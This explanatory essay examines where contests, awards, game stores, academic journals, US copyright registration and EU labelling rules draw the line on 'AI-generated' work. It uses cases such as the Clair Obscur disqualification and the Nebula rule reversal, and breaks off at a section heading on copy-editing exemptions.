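# Where rules draw the line on "AI-generated" in contests, journals, copyright registration and EU labelling

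## What a rule about AI use has to decide

Contests, academic journals, copyright offices and governments now have rules for works made with artificial intelligence (AI), but they differ over which works the rules cover and what "AI-generated" means. The organisers of one video-game award disqualified a game because its developers had used AI for temporary artwork. The US Copyright Office registers works that contain AI images and excludes only the images from protection. Under the European Commission's reading of EU law, an AI translation needs no mark, but a photograph needs one if AI has removed a person from it and the removal changes the picture's meaning.

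Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or code from a model trained on examples. The user usually steers it with a prompt, a written instruction that may be three words long or may detail subject, style, lighting and mood, and can revise the prompt if the result disappoints. Much of the result still comes from the software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a recognisable poem on that subject, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

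People also use AI through built-in features of ordinary tools, such as cameras, photo editors and spelling checkers, and may not notice it. Only some of these features generate new material. A camera that finds a face and focuses on it adds nothing to the picture, while an eraser that removes the face has to generate something to fill the gap. The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, cites film companies that described using AI to correct colour and sharpen detail, and musicians who described using it to mix tracks. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, acknowledges in its disclosure form that many modern game development environments have AI tools built in, as PCGamesN reported. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which writes recommendations for medical journals,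 calls the use of AI "ubiquitous".

A rule therefore usually has to deal with work that both a person and a machine contributed to. Copyright officials faced an early form of this problem in 1965, when Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights, wrote that the crucial question was whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had conceived and executed the work itself. His colleague Barbara Ringer added that the Copyright Office could not refuse registration merely because someone had used a computer in some way.

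An illustrated essay about a flood could involve AI in five ways. The writer drafts the text herself and runs an AI spelling checker over it. She asks a chatbot to rewrite one paragraph that reads badly, and an AI system then translates the whole text for publication in another language. For the cover, she generates a picture of the flooded town from prompts and paints over it. She also uses the AI tool on her phone to erase a passer-by from the edge of her photograph of a flooded street, and the tool fills the gap with generated water and wall.

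### Five places to draw the line

A threshold is the amount or kind of AI use at which a rule begins to apply. The lowest possible threshold is any use at all while the work is being made. A rule that combines this threshold with exclusion is an any-stage ban, which shuts out a work even if nothing from the AI remains in it. The Indie Game Awards adopted such a ban. ScreenHub reported in *The Indie Game Awards 2025* that games developed with generative AI "in any fashion" were ineligible. The organisers then disqualified *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, whose developers had used AI only for placeholder assets, according to Windows Central. Under a ban like this, the flood writer's work would be excluded even if she deleted the chatbot's paragraph and restored her own, because she had already used the chatbot.

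A rule can instead cover only AI material that remains in the finished work. Valve did this when it revised the Steam form in January 2026. Developers must report AI content that ships with the game and that players consume, but not their use of code helpers and similar tools, according to PC Gamer. Under such a rule, the deleted paragraph would not matter. The cover is harder to classify if the writer's paint hides every generated pixel but she has kept the generator's composition, because the rule-maker must then decide whether a composition is material.

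A rule could also set a threshold by amount. In US registration, applicants must exclude AI-generated content that is "more than de minimis", meaning more than a legally insignificant amount. The U.S. Copyright Office gives no percentage, but compares the test to its existing practice on brief quotes and short phrases from earlier works. Even with a percentage, the rule would have to specify what to count. The chatbot rewrote one paragraph of the flood essay, perhaps a thirtieth of the text, but the translation system supplied every word that the foreign reader sees. The EU does not use proportion in this way, and its exemptions depend mainly on what the AI did to the content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, content that mixes human and AI material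 still qualifies as synthetic.

The central test in US copyright is whether a person controlled the expression, meaning the words, shapes or sounds. The U.S. Copyright Office compares prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist, who works out how to depict the subject the client names. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author, while the Authors Guild argued in effect that unpredictable output breaks the link between conceiving a work and executing it. In its 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give enough control with the technology then generally available. It also held that whether a system assists a person or stands in for human creativity depends on how someone uses it, whatever kind of system it is. Under this test, the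 flood writer could claim her brushwork on the cover, if it is creative enough, but not the image that came from the prompts.

Finally, a rule-maker can ask whether the audience would be misled. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A cover that is plainly a painting deceives nobody about the flood, but a photorealistic cover showing the same town with water up to the church roof might. For the photograph, the effect of the erasure matters more than its size. The European Commission lists removing people from an image among the changes that require a mark, where this changes the image's meaning and substance. Removing a stranger from a street scene probably changes little. But if the essay offers the picture as proof that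 the police had cleared the street, removing the stranger hides evidence that they had not.

The five thresholds sort the flood essay's uses of AI quite differently.

| Use of AI | Any use | Remains in the work | Amount | Control of expression | Audience misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling check | Yes, if the rule covers the checker | A few corrected letters | Trivial | Writer | No |
| Rewritten paragraph | Yes | Yes | One paragraph | Writer's content, chatbot's wording | Unlikely |
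| Translation | Yes | Yes | Every sentence | Writer's original, system's wording | Not if accurate |
| Painted-over cover | Yes | Yes, at least in the composition | Depends on the overpainting | Divided | If it passes for a photograph |
| Erased passer-by | Yes | Yes, in the filled gap | Part of one photograph | Mostly the writer | If the absence changes the meaning |

Lawyers distinguish a bright-line rule, which one plain fact settles, from a standard, which contains a word such as "substantial" and needs judgment in each case. "Did anyone use generative AI?" is a bright-line question once the rule-maker has said which tools count. Questions of control and deception call for standards. The U.S. Copyright Office writes that "few bright-line rules are possible", and the European Commission wants a case-specific assessment of whether an alteration is substantial. Standards lead to disputes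 over borderline cases, especially because there is no sharp boundary between assistance and generation. The drafters of an EU code of practice at first separated "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content but later dropped the distinction, according to aicentral's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*.

An any-use rule requires less judgment, but breaches can be hard to prove. The flood writer may be the only person who knows whether they used a chatbot on an early draft. By contrast, anyone can look at the published cover, but people may still disagree about whether it deceives.

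### What happens to a work over the line

Exclusion is the harshest of the usual consequences because it applies however much of the work is human. The ENNIE Awards, for tabletop role-playing games, exclude products that contain generative AI or whose makers had help from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, starting with the 2025–2026 cycle. Geek Native quoted a rule that covers "visual, written, or edited content". Read literally, it would disqualify the whole flood essay for one rewritten paragraph, even though the writer left the reporting and the photographs alone.

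A disclosure rule permits AI use but requires the maker to report it. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask at submission whether authors used AI-assisted technologies, and authors should describe any use in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. This threshold is nearly as low as that of the Indie Game Awards, but an author who reports using a chatbot can still publish. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* treats AI spelling and grammar correction as generally acceptable and leaves editors to judge AI-generated content in the context of the work. Editors may in some circumstances treat nondisclosure as misconduct.

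In US copyright registration, the consequence is that the applicant must disclaim the AI-generated part, describing it in a field for excluded material and claiming only the rest. An applicant who is unsure how to do this can just state that the work contains AI material, and the U.S. Copyright Office will follow up. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material. Failing to disclose such material is risky because the Office can cancel a registration if the application omitted essential information. A court can also disregard the registration in an infringement case if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the truth would have led to a refusal.

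In the EU, the consequence is a label, and the duty to attach it does not always fall on the person who made the work. The provider, which supplies the AI system, must build in a machine-readable mark. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, must tell the audience when content is a deepfake. If erasing the passer-by changes the meaning of the flood photograph, the company that supplies the phone's AI tool has to ensure the mark. The writer has to add a visible label only if she is working professionally and the picture meets the deepfake definition, so a private person who makes the same edit for a family album does not need one.

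How low a threshold can sensibly go depends on which of these consequences follows. A journal can ask authors to report using a spelling checker without much harm, since the report takes one sentence, although many trivial reports may be of little use to editors. Taking away a prize over a spelling checker gives entrants a reason to hide that they used one, a worry Windows Central raised about the Indie Game Awards. Milder consequences may reduce concealment, but the editors' committee, ICMJE, warns that authors may not disclose AI use even when an editor asks.

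### What each institution protects

A contest protects fair competition among entrants. Judges compare what people can do, and an entrant who generates a cover in a minute may beat one who spent a month painting. This concern is strongest for AI material that the judges see and score. It is weaker for a placeholder that the developers replaced before release, although early AI help can still save a team time and money that its rivals had to spend.

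Journals need someone to be accountable for the claims they publish. The ICMJE holds that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy ...". If the flood essay misstates the height of the water, the human author is responsible whether or not AI wrote the sentence. A journal therefore has more reason to require authors to disclose and check AI text than to forbid it. The committee's editors regard many uses as very helpful, especially for people writing outside their first language.

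The U.S. Copyright Office applies the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only expression created by a person. The Office traces the rule through an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph and a later appeals court ruling that a monkey could not register copyright in pictures it took with a camera. Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter argued in the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine copyright's constitutional goals. The rule applies regardless of a work's quality or its creator's honesty about using AI, so the flood writer would have no copyright in the generated part of her cover even if she told every reader exactly how she made it.

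EU law protects the public against deception. The European Commission says the transparency duties should reduce risks including impersonation, misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, and damage to democratic processes and trust. The duties don't depend on skill or authorship, so some results would look odd in a contest, most clearly for the translation of the flood essay. A machine produced every word the foreign reader sees, but the Commission lists AI translation among the minor changes that need no mark, because the meaning stays the same. A medical journal would want the author to report the same translation, because the author is responsible for any mistranslated figure. The Copyright Office would have to ask who determined the wording, and the ENNIE Awards would reject the essay.

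## Contests, awards and game stores: the rules and the entries they caught

Contest rules on AI are often just a sentence or two long, so whether an entry qualifies can depend on a single verb. Organisers exclude works that someone "developed", "wrote" or "altered" with generative AI, and each verb covers a different part of the creative process. Many entrants must also sign a declaration, which may be broader than the rule itself.

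### Bans on use at any stage

The Indie Game Awards' ban is in the organisers' FAQ, which The A.V. Club quoted: "games developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination". Because the ban applies to development, it covers early experiments as well as the finished game. It sets no minimum amount of AI use and exempts no tools. Read literally, it excludes a game if one programmer accepted one suggestion from an AI code assistant. The organisers gave notice of the ban, which ScreenHub reported when nominations opened for games released between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. But some of those games had been in development for years by then, and a studio that had experimented with generative AI in 2022 could not undo that.

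In a single day, the Nebula Awards went from allowing some use of large language models (LLMs) to banning it at any stage. SFWA, the association of science fiction and fantasy writers that gives the awards, explained its new AI rules on 19 December 2025 in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). The rules excluded only works "wholly written" with LLM tools. A writer who had used an LLM at any point had to disclose this when accepting a nomination, and SFWA would then tell voters on the final ballot what the tool had done. The association's vice president, Anthony Eichenlaub, said much of the thinking behind that year's rule changes came down to trusting the voters.

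Many members were furious. The writer Jason Sanford objected that disclosure came too late, because a place on the final ballot is itself an honour, and a partly generated story on the ballot keeps a human-written one off it. SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* support his point, because the final ballot normally holds the six works with the most nominations in each category. Under the December wording, members would have nominated works before hearing about any AI use. The label could then have changed how they voted among the six finalists, but it would not have put the seventh-placed story on the ballot.

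Later the same day, SFWA's president, Kate Ristau (2025), announced in *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* that the board had changed "wholly" to "either wholly or partially" and replaced the promise to inform voters with "those works will be disqualified". SFWA apologised three days later. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman described both the outrage and the retreat as predictable.

The board kept the sentence about disclosure and replaced only its ending. A finalist must still report any LLM use when accepting the nomination, but doing so now means disqualification, so a writer who used an LLM can keep her place only by hiding it and not being caught. Under the morning's version, reporting it would at most have lost the writer some votes.

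The amended wording covers LLM use "at any point during the writing process", but the rules do not define that process. A novelist who asked a chatbot which fish live in a river, and then typed every word herself, can't tell from the text whether she is eligible. The clause mentions only LLM tools, so on a literal reading a comic with pictures from an image generator could still qualify in the Nebulas' comics category if a person wrote the script, unless the generator itself counts as an LLM tool.

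The clause also applies to the award year that began on 1 January 2025, so authors had already published nearly a year's worth of eligible work when the board adopted it. In the same rules, the board commits to making "every attempt" to avoid changes while members are nominating or voting, but acknowledges that this may sometimes be impossible. Authors can also challenge a decision, an option few contests with AI bans advertise. The awards commissioner rules first, a three-person committee hears appeals, and the author can then apply to the board.

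### Bans on AI material in the entry

The Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI) bars members from using generative AI to "generate, rewrite, illustrate, or alter any portion of work" they submit. The ban, set out in its *Generative AI Policy* (2023, extended in September 2026), covers awards, grants, critiques, portfolio showcases and the society's online bookstore.

The policy's verbs "generate" and "illustrate" cover new text and pictures. "Rewrite" covers a chatbot's revision of a paragraph the author drafted, even if every idea in it is hers. "Alter" is the broadest and seems to include using a photo tool to remove an object and fill the gap. "Any portion" means that even a small AI part counts. The policy's older introduction is narrower because it opposes "text-prompted" generative AI, and many editing tools need no written prompt.

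Members must also tick a box confirming that "no GenAI was used in the creation of their text or images". This declaration goes further than the ban. An author might ask a chatbot for ten plot ideas, reject them all and write a different story. The chatbot would not have generated or altered any portion of the submission, but the author may feel unable to say that she used no AI in creating it. A cautious author would withdraw in this situation, while others would tick the box in good faith.

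SCBWI may also ask finalists for preliminary sketches, drafts, revision history or layered source files, and it can disqualify a finalist who does not provide reasonable evidence. Members of its Advisory Council review suspected cases individually, and the society has ruled out using AI detectors. A writer who saves each revision over the last may have little evidence to show, even if she has never used a chatbot.

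None of the four verbs comes with an exemption for spelling or grammar software. The 2027 policy of the Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, bars edited AI text and AI translation but allows grammar tools. The organisers may still have to decide whether whole new sentences proposed by a grammar tool count as AI text.

### Human performance and authorship at the Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences at first left AI almost entirely to its voters. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (April 2025) stated that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far a person had been "at the heart of the creative authorship". This standard excluded no film, and the Academy didn't specify how much weight to give it, so two voters could apply it in opposite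 ways without breaking a rule.

A year later the Academy added conditions for acting and screenplay awards. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and states that screenplays "must be human-authored". The Academy also reserved the right to ask film-makers how they used AI and about human authorship. The rules apply to feature films released in 2026.

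Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer from the production company Particle6, is an obvious target of the acting rule. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) reports that the character's Instagram account said in March that she couldn't wait to go to the Oscars. The rule is harder to apply when a person acts the part and software changes how they sound. Binns and Thomas (2026) trace the new rules to disputes in the 2025 awards season over two such films, *The Brutalist*, which used AI voice modification, and *Emilia Pérez*, which used voice cloning. The announcement does not say how much software can change a performance before it stops being "demonstrably" human. The consent requirement addresses a different problem, because copying a real actor's face or voice without permission would be equally objectionable however good the copy was.

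"Human-authored" is just as open to interpretation. A writer who takes one line of dialogue from a chatbot has still written the screenplay in the ordinary sense, but SFWA would disqualify the same script from a Nebula. The US Copyright Office has published long explanations of how it judges works that mix human and AI material. In its announcement, the Academy doesn't define the phrase and only reserves the right to ask questions.

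Both conditions apply to individual award categories, so they are narrower than a ban on films. A synthetic character in a leading role cannot win an acting award, but the announcement does not disqualify the film from awards for its costumes or score. Binns and Thomas stress that the Academy has not banned AI and has left voters to judge whether people drove a film's creative direction. According to NPR, the Academy compared AI with sound, colour and computer-generated imagery, and said that its rules had always changed alongside technology.

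### Disclosure on Steam

Valve requires developers to report AI use before it will release their games on Steam. For a long time the question was broad. Valve's developer documentation, *Content Survey*, defines pre-generated content as any art, code, sound or other material made with AI tools during development. A second category covers material that AI generates during play. Developers who use AI this way must also describe the safeguards that stop it from producing illegal content, and Valve refuses adults-only sexual content generated during play.

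The revised form of January 2026 is narrower because it exempts code helpers. GosuGamers quoted its statement that "efficiency gains through the use of these tools is not the focus", and listed artwork, music, narrative text and localisation among the content that developers must still report. In March 2026 the documentation still named code as reportable content, so developers could get conflicting answers from it and the form.

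Steam's list includes localisation, which means translating and adapting a game, whereas the EU doesn't require AI translation to be marked. Valve wants customers to know what they are buying, and a customer may care about clumsy dialogue even if the translation is accurate.

Valve's staff compare the survey answers with the game files and the store page before release. They can spot pictures that look AI-generated, but they would find it much harder to tell whether AI wrote a function in the game's code. The January revision therefore removed a duty that Valve could barely check. Developers who admit using AI also face only a mild penalty, because their games stay on sale and buyers decide for themselves. Some buyers evidently don't mind AI use, since *Slotbound*, which one developer made with generative AI tools, grossed more than $1 million in its first week on Steam, according to Wen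 (2026), in *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure*.

| Rule | What it covers | Deciding words | Tools exempted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indie Game Awards | All of development | "developed using generative AI" | None named | Ineligibility |
| Nebula Awards, amended December 2025 | The writing process | "at any point" | None named, but the clause mentions only LLM tools | Disqualification |
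| SCBWI, September 2026 | The submission, and its creation through the declaration | "generate, rewrite, illustrate, or alter any portion" | None named | Refusal, disqualification or loss of the award |
| Oscars, 2026 rules | Acted roles and screenplays | "demonstrably performed by humans"; "human-authored" | No general limit on tools | Ineligibility in that category |
| Steam, January 2026 form | Content that ships and that players consume | "efficiency gains" are "not the focus" | Code helpers and similar tools | Disclosure |

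### The case of *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*

The best-known game to lose awards under a ban on AI use at any stage is *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game from the French studio Sandfall Interactive. Within days of its release in April 2025, players posted screenshots of a pillar covered in posters whose text and images looked AI-generated. Sandfall removed the posters, and its patch note referred to a "placeholder texture" (a temporary image used until an artist finishes the real one), according to PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur*. GamesBeat reported that custom work replaced the AI assets within five days.

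That summer the studio's co-founder François Meurisse told the Spanish newspaper El País that Sandfall had used "some AI, but not much". The paper later updated its article with the studio's explanation that the placeholder came from a brief experiment with the new technology in 2022 and had shipped by accident. Sandfall also said that the current game contained no assets made with generative AI.

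Sandfall also entered the game for the Indie Game Awards, and its representative agreed that the studio had used no generative AI in development. On 18 December 2025 the game won Game of the Year and Debut Game. The same day, Sandfall confirmed to the organisers that it had used AI art in production, and two days later the nomination committee withdrew both prizes. VGC's *Clair Obscur* reported that they went to the next-ranked games, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

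The studio broke the ban and also made a false declaration, and either would have been a fault without the other. The 2022 experiment would have broken the ban even if every generated poster had been removed before release. If Sandfall had reported it on the entry form, the game would still have been ineligible, but nobody would have been misled. A studio that hid its AI use from a contest with a disclosure rule would be at fault even if the contest allowed that use. In its statement, reproduced in Push Square's *PS5 Fave Expedition 33 Disqualified from Indie Game Awards* (2025), the committee mentioned the declaration first but gave the confirmed use of AI art as the reason for disqualifying the game. Mike Towndrow of the committee also said that the use went against the awards' regulations.

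It is harder to say whether the declaration was dishonest. The representative who signed it may not have known about a few textures from three years earlier, or may have taken "development" to mean the game as it stood after the patch. The studio had also discussed its AI use with a national newspaper, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to keep that use secret. But players had complained publicly about the posters and the studio had patched them, so somebody at Sandfall knew the correct answer was yes. The organisers could have found the same screenshots before they announced the winners.

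The organisers have a good case under their own rules. They had published the rule, the entrant had accepted it, and other studios may have turned down useful tools to comply. Making an exception for the most celebrated game of the year would have been unfair to those studios. The ban also spared the committee an argument about how much a pillar of posters contributed to the game.

Critics can reply that the posters had almost nothing to do with why the game won. It took nine prizes at The Game Awards the same month, including Best Art Direction, and players had been seeing human-made replacements since the spring. Sandfall's admission made it easy to tell which side of the line the game fell on, so Windows Central went too far in calling the decision an example of "an impossible line to draw". A stronger criticism is that the rule treats a discarded experiment the same way as a game full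 of generated art.

A threshold based on what remains in the work would have produced different results in April and December. In April the posters were in the game that customers bought, and Steam's form would probably have required the studio to report them. By December they were gone. *Expedition 33* is therefore an imperfect test of a ban on material that is no longer in the work, since some of that material was briefly on sale. Because developers keep changing their games after release, a rule about the finished work must specify which version counts.

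Fairness between entrants seems not to have been the organisers' only concern. In the same announcement, they withdrew a third award, from the makers of *Chantey*, because the game's publisher belonged to the arms manufacturer Palmer Luckey. According to The A.V. Club, Towndrow said this went against the show's values. A contest that chooses winners partly by values can refuse AI on principle, without proving that it gave anyone an advantage.

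### A ban by jurors and the ten lines in *Big Walk*

Nineteen jurors at the Independent Games Festival (IGF) took a similar position without any rule. On 9 November 2026, they announced that they would not vote for any game that used generative AI in any capacity. *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote'* (Plunkett, 2026) reproduces their full statement. The jurors list ecological, economic and psychological harms, along with harm to workers and to reliable information, and say that these "do not depend on what is generated". They include code because they regard programming as creative work and object to training models on programmers' past work without consent.

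This reasoning explains why someone might want a threshold of zero. If the jurors object to supporting an industry they consider harmful, any use counts, just as a boycott covers small purchases. Ten lines of generated code would matter much less than ten thousand if the objection were to unfair advantage. SCBWI gives a partly similar reason, accusing AI developers of copying human work without credit or payment.

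The pledge does not bind the festival, and the IGF's *Game Submission Info & FAQ* for 2027 contains no AI rule. The statement says that the festival's leaders approved its release, while other jurors had significant reservations. Kerr (2026) reported in *We feel responsible to push past defeatism* that the signatories also called on award organisers to adopt an anti-AI policy.

Even without a policy, the pledge could affect results because IGF juries are small. Each has seven to ten members, who can nominate as many games as they like, and the games with the most nominations become finalists. If three members of an eight-person jury had signed, a game made with AI could get at most five nominations from that jury, while a game made without AI could get eight. The effect depends on how the 19 signatories are spread across the juries.

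*Big Walk*, a co-operative game from the Australian studio House House, slowed down briefly at sunrise and sunset, and a chatbot helped the developers find a fix of about ten lines, according to *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026). House House said it had used LLMs sparingly near the end of development, mainly for research, and had sometimes copied snippets as a starting point for its own code. PC Gamer's *Big Walk developer reveals it used generative AI 'sparingly'* reported the studio's estimate that this affected "well under 0.1%" of the game's code. The studio had used no generative AI for anything else in the game.

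The IGF appears not to have disqualified *Big Walk*, although Demonxz95 wrote in *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk* that it had. Popular AI noted on 1 December that the festival had announced no disqualification. Two days later, Wen reported that the jurors' statement, which many people had read as a ban, was not the organisation's official position.

Players also complained that *Big Walk* had no AI notice on Steam. It probably didn't need one under the January 2026 form. The code ships with the game, but the form exempts code helpers and asks about content that players see, hear or read. The older documentation suggests the game did need a notice, because it lists code by name. The 19 jurors would not vote for a use of AI that Steam probably allowed House House to leave unlabelled.

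In Wen's article, Osama Dorias, a signatory, agreed that House House did not deserve to be the scapegoat, since other independent studios had also reported AI use to the festival but not on Steam. He still stood by the pledge, comparing it to other reasons a juror might privately rule out a game, such as a huge team or questionable funding. The comparison is reasonable for one juror's vote, but it works less well for a public pledge by 19 people after the deadline. Entries had closed on 13 September, eight weeks earlier, so developers had finished and submitted their games without knowing about the pledge. Robin Ward, another developer, thought House House would have been less likely to use a chatbot if it had known that doing so would end its chances of winning the award.

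Ward's own game is a borderline case under a ban on AI at any stage. The image generator Midjourney made the pictures in the original version of *The Roottrees Are Dead*. The commercial remaster on Steam, which Ward co-developed, replaced all of them with art made by humans, who used the generated pictures as reference. Ward accepts that the remaster would still be an AI game to people who say "no AI means no AI". The IWGB, a British game workers' union, takes that strict view in a manifesto that objects to AI even for early concept art and reference material. Under a rule about what remains in the finished work, whether the remaster counts as an AI game would depend on how closely the new pictures follow the old ones.

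These disputes are weak evidence of how well the bans work in general. Players saw the posters in *Expedition 33*, and the public knows about the ten lines in *Big Walk* because House House described them. A studio that used a code assistant and kept quiet would not be found out in either way. Famous games also attract far more scrutiny than obscure ones, so the known breaches may be a poor sample of all breaches. An organiser considering a similar ban would mainly want to know how many entrants gave up AI because of it, and that can't be learned from a withdrawn prize.

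### The flood essay under two of these rules

Suppose the flood writer's essay is for children, and she enters it for an SCBWI award. The generated cover breaks the rule, and her overpainting is unlikely to make it eligible, because AI generated at least a portion of the picture. The chatbot's paragraph also breaks the rule, because the chatbot did what the policy calls "rewrite". So does the photograph with the passer-by erased, if her phone's tool uses generative AI, because the tool altered the photograph and invented a patch of water and wall. The translation matters only if she submits it. Her AI spelling checker is a doubtful case. It altered a few letters, and the policy doesn't exempt such tools, but it seems unlikely that SCBWI wants to disqualify authors for using them.

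If she restores her own paragraph, paints a new cover and uses the original photograph, the submission itself complies. But she still has to tick the box stating that she used no generative AI in its creation, and she did use it, for versions she threw away. SCBWI might never find out. The layered files from the first cover would show the generated picture under the paint, but the files for the new cover would not, and the restored paragraph would show no sign that she had used AI.

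The same writer has an easier time on Steam, where none of these uses of AI would stop her from selling her work. She turns the essay into a short narrative game and fills in the January 2026 form. She can leave out the spelling checker because it is an efficiency tool. She has to report the chatbot's paragraph if players will read it, but not if she has restored her own. She also has to report the AI translation, which counts as localisation, and the painted-over cover, which counts as artwork. The patch in the photograph is tiny, but the published descriptions of the form mention no minimum size, so she should probably report it too. Valve's survey asks developers to describe their AI use in detail, so she can explain that the AI filled a gap at the edge of one picture.

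## Academic journals and conferences: what authors may use and must report

Most large academic publishers now let authors use AI and ask them to report it, as Steam does with game developers. Publishers disagree about which uses are too small to report. An author who uses a chatbot to smooth her paper's English need not declare it at *Science* but should at a Springer Nature journal. Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. The publishers' association STM proposed a common vocabulary in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), but left each publisher to write its own policy.

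### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

Publishers agree that AI cannot be an author. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, compared 49 policies in *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) and found none that allows it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals on misconduct, argued, like the ICMJE, that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. It added that they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements because they are not legal entities. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) adds that an author must be able to approve the final version and agree to its submission.

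If a reader notices that two graphs in a published paper are identical, the editor writes to the authors, who have to find the original data, explain the duplication and agree to a correction. If they invented the data, their university can discipline them. A chatbot might draft a helpful reply to the editor, but it cannot sign a correction or be disciplined. The argument would therefore still hold if AI wrote better.

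One objection is that this rule lets people take credit for work a machine did. Journals answer it by requiring disclosure, which works only if authors are honest.

Editors can quickly apply the authorship rule by checking whether every name in the byline belongs to a person. The line between polishing and writing is much harder to apply because editors normally see only the finished text. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) warned in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) that editors may struggle to tell text that AI wrote and an author edited from text that an author wrote and AI edited.

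The authorship rule is easy to apply partly because it doesn't depend on how much the AI did. If a chatbot drafts a whole paper and the byline lists only people, the paper complies with this rule, even if it breaks others.

### How *Science* dropped its ban

*Science* began with a near-total ban. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, its editor-in-chief Holden Thorp wrote an editorial titled "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author". According to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, Thorp ruled out any text, figures, images or graphics from AI tools and treated violations as seriously as plagiarism and altered images. The ban covered the manuscript but not the research behind it. A biologist could use AI to analyse her data if she described this in the methods section, but she could not use ChatGPT to write the resulting graph's caption.

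The ban lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023, the *Science* journals began to accept AI-written text from authors who acknowledged it, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained that they had started with a "very restrictive stance" because they thought it prudent to wait until it was clearer which uses the scientific community would accept. They also pointed to new policies from several editors' organisations, including the ICMJE.

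Both reasons concern professional opinion. The reversal shows that a leading journal found a flat ban on AI text hard to keep once its peers had chosen disclosure. It is weak evidence that such a ban is unworkable, because Thorp and Vinson did not argue that authors were ignoring the ban or that editors could not enforce it.

The November terms required authors to mention AI in the cover letter and the acknowledgments, and to give the full prompt and the tool's version in the methods section. *Science* has since relaxed them. Its current guidelines, as Manusights summarises them, require authors to declare AI use for drafting and translation but not for refining language, searching the literature or gathering references. *Science* still asks authors, in its broader editorial policies, to mention AI writing aids in the cover letter, so an author who used AI only to polish her English could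 find conflicting instructions on whether to disclose it.

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted a restrictive policy in October 2026, on the assumption that a rule that is too strict is less risky than one that is too loose. Like Thorp in 2023, the editors expect to revise the policy as opinion settles (BJPS 2026). They also argue that philosophy is "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding, not merely at producing truths, a reason that would still apply once opinion had settled. Unlike the Nebula Awards, the journal applies its new rules only to new submissions, though its editors may still act on earlier papers if the AI use amounts to research misconduct.

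### What authors report, and where

Several publishers distinguish between using AI to help with the writing and using it in the research. A researcher who had AI sort her interview transcripts must describe this in the methods section, because other researchers need the details to judge or repeat the analysis. Help with the writing is usually disclosed elsewhere: Elsevier asks for a separate declaration just before the references, and the JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, uses the acknowledgments. COPE, however, asks for all AI use to be disclosed in the methods section or a similar one.

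ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI to its recommendations in January. It asks authors to name the tool and state what they used it for, and it does not let them cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

Publishers also differ in how much detail they require. The JAMA Network revised its policy in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors must now state the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it. They must also confirm that they take responsibility for the result.

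Elsevier supplies a model sentence with blanks for the tool and the reason. An author could write "to improve readability" whether a chatbot tidied one paragraph or rewrote the whole discussion section, and the reader would not learn which passages the chatbot changed. However, Elsevier advises authors to keep prompts, outputs and tracked changes, which an editor can ask to see.

The preprint repository arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, requires them to report significant use of generative AI for text, following the standards of their subject. It does not accept AI as an author. Its toughest measure is for unchecked LLM output. Research Information reported that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, warned in May 2026 that authors could face a one-year submission ban if a paper contains clear evidence of it. Moderators don't have to judge how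 much AI is too much. They need only find something that an attentive author would have removed, so a careful author can use AI heavily without risking the ban.

Much machine-learning research is published mainly at conferences, and two of the largest differ on whether authors must disclose using an LLM for writing. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors to disclose any use of LLMs, including help with grammar and wording. NeurIPS told authors in 2025 that they need not declare an LLM used only for writing, editing or formatting, as long as it did not affect the core method, rigour or originality of the research.

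### The copy-editing exemption, tested on one sentence

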